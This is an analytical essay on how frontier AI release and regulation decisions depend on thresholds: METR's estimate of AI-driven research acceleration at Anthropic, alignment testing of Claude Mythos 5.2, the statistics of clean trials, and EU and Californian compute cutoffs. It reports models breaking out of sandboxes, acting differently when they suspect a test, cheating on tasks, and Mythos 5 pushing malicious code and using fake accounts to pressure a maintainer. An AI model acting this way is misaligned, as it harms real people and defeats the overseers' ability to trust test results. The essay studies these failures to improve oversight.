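Anthropic could have settled much of this before anyone had results. The rule needed to name an indicator, such as the capability index, state whether it covered unreleased models and those of other developers, and set a baseline period. METR's choice of March 2024 to October 2025 is defensible, and its own trial, in which the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, gives it some support. But if AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in 2025, the baseline is too fast and the true acceleration is greater than 1.9.

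The rule also had to state whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval counts, because the central estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold and the upper end of 2.8 is well above it. Under the cautious presumption Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, the upper end would have counted, and METR's result would have put the company over the threshold. Version 3.4 instead treats the threshold as crossed when Anthropic determines that it has been, without specifying which presumption applies.

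If the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. This figure is only an illustration, because it ignores the uncertainty about which analysis is right. A company that would act at a 5% chance of danger would not need to wait for a better measurement. In a survey like the one in February, an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have had to answer "unlikely".

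Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a more specific rule, based on how long a company takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If this used to take 12 months and AI cuts it to four, the pace of software progress has tripled, and the company should regard the AI as very dangerous. A doubling, or three years' progress in 18 months, serves as an early warning. In Anthropic's own example, where software and computing power contribute equally, tripling the pace of software progress doubles the overall pace, while doubling it raises the overall pace to only 1.5 times its previous level. Forethought acknowledges that a very sudden acceleration would leave little time between the warning and the danger, so it adds a second warning sign based on the research tasks AI can do by itself.

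A fixed formula has drawbacks, because benchmarks can become too easy for newer models and a company whose duties depend on an index has a reason to influence how that index scores its models. Anthropic could still have published a default formula and reserved the right to depart from it with a written explanation. Readers could then at least have seen that it had departed from the formula and asked why.

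### Evidence that only insiders can check

Anthropic gave METR access to unusually sensitive information, including measurements of training runs and forecasts for a future model. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

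Publishing details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same, and so increase the danger that the threshold is meant to signal. The details are also commercially valuable, and the policy explicitly allows redactions to protect trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety concerns and commercial interests each contributed to a particular redaction.

METR reduced the damage from redactions by keeping the right to disclose that they had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes its analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to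 combine it. The hidden evidence may therefore be stronger than the public evidence but still inconclusive.

A rule fixed in advance would also make redactions less harmful. An outside evaluator could apply a published formula to secret data and report only the ratio and its uncertainty, and readers would still know what the number meant. METR's result for the capability index works almost like this, but its broader judgement doesn't, because outsiders can't reconstruct how METR used the hidden evidence to get from 1.9 to "about twice".

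The study still changed some minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What crossing the threshold changed

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy's wording allowed it to do so without deciding whether 1.9 counted as 2. METR's study may have prompted the announcement, but the reasons in the filing do not show whether it did.

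As GovAI explains, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It does not oblige the company to stop training or withdraw a model. The goals include doing ambitious security research, keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to check them for problems, and systematically assessing how its models behave. Anthropic treats these goals as public targets, not hard commitments. It had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold crossed.

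The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse them. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second condition is hard to satisfy with several companies near the frontier.

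One firmer duty is that Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers highly capable models and contains redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. METR had already reviewed the research sections of both 2026 reports, so the duty mainly makes an existing practice compulsory. For these decisions, a more precise measurement would have been of little use to Anthropic, because a result of 2.1 would have required few actions that the company was not already taking at 1.9.

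Even the duty of review is uncertain. The policy calls a model highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, but in November Anthropic concluded that the company had crossed it because of models it did not yet have. On a literal reading, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without having a current model that triggers a compulsory review.

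## What a clean alignment test can decide before a release

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of dangerous misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developer or users, for example by sabotaging research it was asked to help with. Unlike capability tests, alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a chance to misbehave, and the developer hopes to find no misbehaviour. Such a clean result can mislead whoever approves the release if there were too few trials to catch rare misbehaviour, or if the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

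### The evidence on Mythos 5.2

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The alignment tests in their system card cover cheating during training, impossible tasks, honesty, bias in the model's own favour, and willingness to publish harmful content where programmers download shared code. Anthropic also watched how the model behaved in pilot use.

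One test put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment it was supposed to stay inside. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% of scenarios, and Mythos 5, the model at the centre of a serious incident that summer, did so in 39%.

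Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness in its automated audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice or action in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

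The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a higher figure with a different measure. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two percentages are compatible, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without letting that affect its decision. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

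Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was low, though he disputed Anthropic's separate judgement about the pace of its research. He was less happy with the method. In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately more capable than the last, and judges whether it has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but an outsider can't tell from it which test result would have stopped the release.

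### Why METR agreed with Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had set out the company's fuller argument for earlier models. It raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as rud.is notes. Its eight main claims included that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it was "very unlikely" that severe misalignment ran through all their behaviour undiscovered.

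Four lines of evidence supported the second of those claims: experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic had trained these particular models, and the alignment tests. Anthropic thought each on its own made hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. They are less independent if a model that recognises tests can distort several of them at once, and Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

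METR reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

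METR had raised similar doubts in early 2026, when it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence can help a company decide whether to keep a model on sale, but it isn't available before a first release.

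The argument from limited capabilities is also getting weaker. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. By June 2026, METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It still judged, with some additional information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That leaves much more room for harm than a limit of tens of minutes. As models become more capable, the case for a release will depend more on alignment tests, the part of the evidence METR trusts least.

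In its 2025 review, METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently. This amounts to asking for a result threshold.

### What no failures in 300 trials can establish

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

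Three hundred clean trials therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The developer needs about 30,000 clean trials to support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. A widely used model may need the stricter bound, since a model that does a million tasks a day would still misbehave about 100 times a day at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Real trials are rarely independent, because testers write many variations of the same few scenarios. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction. If 300 trials come in groups of 10 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 158 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If the groups have 25 trials each, the equivalent is about 88 independent trials, and the bound is 3.4%.

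Kaur's main formula measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces a failure if the model is unacceptable, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If the unacceptable failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate by 0.07, about a fourteenfold reduction. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which makes it very weak evidence.

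The relative harm of the two possible errors determines how small the factor has to be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds must fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean trials when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur uses these results to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. Benchmarks of ordinary size work well for common failures, but no affordable number of prompts is enough for sufficiently rare ones.

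Kaur's argument about rare failures holds up well, even though her examples arbitrarily assume that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unacceptable one. If the acceptable model never failed, the number of trials required would fall only from 92,097 to about 46,000. Her treatment of single failures suits alignment less well. When the unacceptable rate is 1%, she counts one failure in 520 trials in the model's favour, because an unacceptable model should have failed about five times. This is sensible for minor, interchangeable failures such as rude replies. But a company that saw one attempt at sabotage in 520 trials would be foolish to feel reassured, since it could examine that attempt and might find a cause that would produce sabotage far more often in other settings. Kaur partly allows for this by treating separately the question of whether a model can produce a harmful output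 at all, which a reproduced failure settles but no number of clean trials can.

The formula also suggests a more efficient approach than running more trials. If a skilled team would expose 90% of unacceptable models and raise a false alarm over 10% of acceptable ones, one clean campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 routine prompts aimed at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. However, the team has to test its methods on a model known to be unacceptable to know that its success rate is 90%. For alignment, someone has to create such a model on purpose, and it may not resemble one that went wrong by accident.

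Clean trials, however many there are, limit the failure rate only in situations like the ones tested. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than every other earlier Claude model, but warned that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In July, AISI gave the same model a hacking puzzle with internet access switched on and its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 10 independent runs in this setting would have had a 90% chance of revealing the problem, whereas a larger sample of Anthropic's usual tests would have helped much less.

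### When the model suspects a test

A hypothetical example shows how evaluation awareness affects a test's value. Before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Safe models pass the test 99% of the time. Dangerous models pass 20% of the time without evaluation awareness and always pass with it. The company adds safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous is above an action threshold of 5%, as in the earlier example.

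If no model suspects it is being tested, 20 of 100 dangerous models and 891 of 900 safe ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20/911, or 2.2%, chance of being dangerous, and the company can release it without the extra safeguards. If dangerous models suspect a test 96% of the time, an average of 96.8 of the 100 pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is then 96.8/987.8, or 9.8%, and the company adds the safeguards, as it would have without a test.

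| How often dangerous models suspect a test | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Decision after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.2% | No extra safeguards |
| 34% of the time | 47% | About 5% | Either |
| 96% of the time | 96.8% | 9.8% | Extra safeguards |

With the earlier costs of 100 for releasing a dangerous model without safeguards and 5 for the safeguards, the test is worth about 2.6 per model at 0% suspicion among dangerous models, and nothing for this decision at 96%.

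This is Kaur's formula with a single trial, in which suspicion reduces q₁ from 80% to 3.2%. More trials would help only if suspicion varied randomly from trial to trial. In that case, 34 passes in a row would bring the chance of danger just below 5%. But if the model recognises the whole family of tests, repeating them adds no evidence. Kaur makes the related point that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the results together can show.

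A model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and still behave exactly as it otherwise would have, and a safe model has nothing to conceal. AISI's 96% therefore measures how often Mythos 5.2 showed suspicion, not how often it hid something. The invented case assumes that dangerous models are suspicious at the same rate and that every suspicious one changes its behaviour. If only a third of the suspicious ones did, and all other dangerous models passed 20% of the time, a model that passed would have just under a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the test would still change the decision.

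The effect of suspicion on behaviour therefore matters more than how common suspicion is, but Anthropic has published much less about the effect. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of its direction or size. In its constitution, Anthropic already asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and that consistency is what needs measuring.

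One small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of a broader set of such environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

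The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line might also have worked as an instruction not to take shortcuts, since it told the model that its behaviour matters. Still, if a single sentence can cut cheating by four-fifths, the sandbox figure of 3.1% may partly reflect the model's suspicions as well as better training. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the same problem for the whole industry. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught their models to do well on those benchmarks.

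### Why failures remain useful

A failed test can be useful even when a pass would not be. In the invented case with 96% suspicion, a failure raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 26%. The company would add safeguards anyway, but the higher risk could justify a more drastic step, such as holding the model back. The chance is only 26% because false alarms outnumber real ones by about three to one. Testers who investigate a failure and rule out a false alarm can be far more confident that the model is dangerous.

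*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. AISI investigated after the July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the episode in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers.

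Real failures have also changed what companies do, while it is less clear that many clean results have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and describes changes to the company's practices. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training to improve safety.

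A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three incidents, in which models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A fourth turned up in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The *n* in the 3/*n* rule should be the number of runs in which the model could have attacked a real system, not 481 million, because in most of those transcripts it probably had no opportunity to do so.

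Replays of real incidents may be more convincing than invented scenarios, because testers already know that the situation can lead to dangerous behaviour. They also make a decision rule easier to write. A developer could commit to testing each new model on replays of every known incident, and to holding the model back if it misbehaved in more than a stated number of runs. Forty-three clean replays of the AISI incident would put the failure rate below about 7%, well under the 21% at which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the original test.

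Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the attacks declined, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of the test, and only better training would be a reason to release a model with fewer safeguards.

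## Compute cutoffs in European and Californian law

In the cases so far, companies decided what to do with their own models. The European Union and California must first decide which models are subject to legal duties, and both do so mainly by how much computation went into training. The European cutoff is 10²⁵ operations and the Californian one is 10²⁶. Both laws allow the cutoffs to change as evidence comes in, so an experiment could inform a revision.

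### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 300 billion weights on 5.6 trillion word fragments takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5.6 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take 317 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days.

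Governments would do better to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A developer can estimate compute beforehand, so a cutoff can trigger an audit before training starts. A cutoff also spares developers below it the cost of complying. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify how much was used.

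*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None yet has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported training runs.

The link between compute and capability is also weakening. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, training a model to reason at length probably took OpenAI less than a tenth of the compute it had spent on the underlying model, GPT-4o. If such training keeps delivering large gains for little compute, a future model could stay far below a cutoff and still exceed the capabilities the cutoff was meant to catch. Users can also get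 more out of a finished model by letting it run for longer, which the European cutoff does not account for, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes.

### The decisions that the laws leave open

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This cutoff sets what EPA calls the baseline condition. The provider of a model above the cutoff has to make the case against the duties, using evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the model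 is below the cutoff, the Commission has to make the case for the duties, and can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Commission must also amend the cutoff, or supplement the benchmarks and indicators used alongside it, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Providers still set many of the criteria themselves. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, because it risked overstating the model's capabilities rather than understating them,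 but no AI Office rule required it.

California's law, SB 53, is simpler. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release such a model, and those with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review. Because the cutoff is a definition rather than a presumption, a developer cannot exempt a model by showing that it is harmless. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes.

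| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model above 10²⁵ keeps the EU duties | European Commission, if the provider contests them | The model's capabilities |
| Whether a model below 10²⁵ gets them | European Commission | Capabilities or impact equal to those of models above |
| Where the EU cutoff lies, and what supplements it | European Commission | How well compute reflects the state of the art |
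| Whether to request corrective measures | AI Office | Its own evaluations and the provider's documents |
| Where California's cutoff lies | State legislature | The department's yearly review |

Californian legislators have considered criteria other than compute. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes an early version of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The legislators later dropped the second criterion and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, reported that the bill also offered an exemption for models above the cutoff that lacked hazardous capabilities, and predicted that developers would often use it. Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 has neither the performance criterion nor the exemption, although according to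 the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 recommends that future safety legislation not rely on computing power alone.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that basic questions about applying SB 53 remained open a year after it passed. These included which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a company's safety framework should be and how to sort incident reports. The report describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York and Illinois have meanwhile drawn on SB 53 for their own frameworks.

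### Frontier models under the Californian line

In December 2026 Anthropic released information relevant to California's review. Most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the statement, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. A reply in the thread points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the law, but as the law is worded, it does not have to publish a transparency report for its models below the cutoff. The European cutoff is ten times lower and probably still covers most of those models.

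This suggests that California should lower its cutoff, but another forecast is evidence against lowering it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European cutoff by the end of 2028. That is a lot for a category that, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), is meant to capture the most advanced models at any given time.

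The two findings conflict because a cutoff can serve two purposes. A cutoff meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should fall over time, since better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute. One meant to catch only the leading models should rise, since cheaper hardware lets more developers cross it. Article 51 lists both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to amend the cutoff, but the first is a reason to lower it and the second a reason to raise it. OpenAI faced the same choice when it compared gpt-oss both with a fixed level of ability and with rival models. Anyone testing a cutoff first has to decide which purpose it serves.

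Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any further training, might avoid some of the problems with compute cutoffs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies limit their progress partly by this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in response but saw drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss gains in reasoning that take little compute, which compute cutoffs also miss.

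### A study to test the cutoff

A regulator that wants to catch dangerous models regardless of the state of the art could move the compute cutoff or add a capability test. To choose, it needs to know which rule better separates the models that should be subject to the legal duties from those that should not.

Researchers could estimate the training compute of 100 models released in one year. A panel of experts would then decide, without seeing those estimates, which models need the duties, after thorough testing that includes attempts to strip out safeguards. This testing has to be separate from the simpler capability test that might go into the law, because otherwise the study would compare that test with itself. The regulator would state how heavily to weigh each kind of error before the panel starts. Because a new rule will apply only to future models, the researchers should also choose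 the rule using the older models in the sample and check it on the newer ones.

In the invented results below, 20 of the 100 models need the duties. Missing one of those 20 counts as a loss of 10, imposing the duties on a model that does not need them counts as a loss of 1, and running the capability test once counts as a loss of 0.1.

| Rule | Missed | Wrongly included | Tests run | Total cost |
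|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | 2 | 22 | 0 | 42 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 9 | 3 | 0 | 93 |
| Above 10²⁵, unless the test clears the model | 3 | 4 | 40 | 38 |
| Test every model, no cutoff | 2 | 14 | 100 | 44 |

California would learn the most from these results. Lowering its cutoff to 10²⁵ would catch seven more models that need the duties and wrongly include 19 more. If missing a model does ten times the harm of wrongly including one, the change would reduce total harm by 7 × 10 − 19, or 51. If changing the law counts as 10 on the same scale, the lower cutoff is worthwhile as long as it catches at least three more models that need the duties (3 × 10 − 19 = 11), so the result threshold is three. This threshold depends heavily on the weights. A legislator who thinks that a missed model does only twice the harm of a wrongly included one should keep the cutoff at 10²⁶, where total harm would be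 21, compared with 26 at 10²⁵.

The Commission already uses 10²⁵ and has less to gain. Adding the test would lower the total by only 4, to 38, which is too little to justify changing the law. Even that reduction depends on a single model. The test clears 18 models that do not need the duties and one that does, and wrongly clearing one more would raise the total to 48. The test is worth adding only if it wrongly clears fewer than about 8% of the models that need the duties, but one error among 18 such models is consistent with a true rate of up to 27%. A study of this size could therefore be a fairly good basis for choosing between the two cutoffs, but it could not show whether the test helps. The provider's right to contest the presumption already works somewhat like the third rule, except that providers decide when to use it and choose which evidence to submit.

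Testing every model would find one of the two models that the European cutoff misses, but it would require 60 more tests and wrongly include ten more models than the third rule. This supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to use compute as a first filter.

A study of past models cannot show how developers would respond to a new rule. They might stop training just below the cutoff, or train a small model on a larger model's outputs.

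No published study seems to have made this comparison. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined the European cutoff for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Kumar and Manning counted the models a cutoff would cover, but their count does not show how many of those models need the duties. The nearest experiment is *Small models, big threats* (2026), which concerns limits on access to computing power rather than legal cutoffs for training. It estimated how much compute several harmful campaigns would need and compared this with common academic and business uses of AI, including audio, video and text generation. Existing limits left enough compute for several of these campaigns, but limits tight enough to stop them would have disrupted many of the legitimate uses. A compute cutoff cannot separate harmful uses from harmless ones that need similar amounts of compute.

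### Whether to wait for the evidence

The researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding decisive evidence before regulating can delay needed rules. A legislature that waits is choosing to keep the existing rule, along with any errors it produces.

The invented figures show how large these costs can be. Suppose California sees a 70% chance that the lower cutoff would save 51 a year and a 30% chance that it would lose 20 a year, and that a one-year study would settle which is true. If the state lowers the cutoff now and runs the study in the meantime, its expected gain for the year is 0.7 × 51 − 0.3 × 20, or 29.7. It pays 10 for the change and has a 30% chance of paying another 10 to reverse it, for an expected 13. If it waits for the study, it has a 70% chance of paying 10 later, for an expected 7. Acting first therefore adds 13 − 7, or 6, to the expected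 cost of changing the cutoff, and is better overall by 29.7 − 6, or 23.7.

With these costs, acting first is better if the lower cutoff has more than about a 44% chance of being an improvement. A legislature that insisted on 95% certainty would often wait when it should act. But if reversing the law cost 100 instead of 10, waiting would be slightly better even at a 70% chance. Much of the disagreement between people who want to regulate now and people who want more evidence may be about how hard it is to repeal a bad rule.

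Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and that acting too late can leave society exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can draw on. Newsom had accepted part of the case against waiting when he vetoed the earlier bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". The warning from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell applies less to a law like SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, than to a legislature that treats disclosure as enough and never returns to the question of what companies may release.

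### Who should have written the standards

The US government had to answer that question in June 2026 without an agreed standard. Evans (2026) reports in *28 June 2026*, a technology newsletter issue, that the government let Anthropic offer its latest models only to a named list of around 100 US companies and government agencies, and that OpenAI's new models faced the same restrictions. Evans complained that officials were banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency".

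Joshua Achiam, who has worked at OpenAI, argued in 2026 that safety advocates had failed to supply release standards that governments could adopt. The companies' own thresholds give his argument some support. No model could reach Anthropic's upper limit for uplift in its trial, OpenAI kept its biology thresholds private, and Anthropic's policy did not specify how to measure a doubling in the pace of research. An official could not have copied any of these into a rule. But the companies held most of the evidence needed to write better thresholds, so advocates do not bear all the blame.

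Martino Lena doubts that fixed standards are the right goal, because the technology changes too fast. She would have regulators publish a list of the value judgements companies make, such as how to count refusals, and require companies to explain what they decided on each. This would make companies easier to compare and challenge. It would not have helped an official in June 2026 who had to approve or refuse a particular model that week.

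Yo Shavit, who has also worked at OpenAI, defended compute limits as a protection for small models. A developer well below a cutoff can publish without hiring lawyers or asking permission, which is an advantage over a rule that tests everyone. But a cutoff determines only which models an official examines, not what results a model needs to pass, so it does not fill the gap that Achiam described. The protection is also justified only if models below the cutoff are harmless, and Anthropic's figures suggest that some very capable models are now below the Californian one.

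### What the House of Commons report asks for

Britain has no cutoff to revise because it has no legislation on the safety of frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps that this leaves. The first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds. The committee thinks the Government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. That decision should come first, since nobody could rank the four rules in the invented study until somebody had decided how serious it is to miss a model.

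The committee also wants evidence of safety before a release. AISI can test models early only if companies cooperate, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before that model's release. In September the committee had invited four companies to give evidence, and it proposed asking whether they should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing. A compute cutoff would take that decision away from them. Parliament would still have to define sufficient evidence, and it could not ask for proof that a model is safe, because even 300 independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1%. A workable law would specify a failure rate, the test conditions and the confidence required. It would also need someone willing to enforce it, since test findings have rarely led to binding action.

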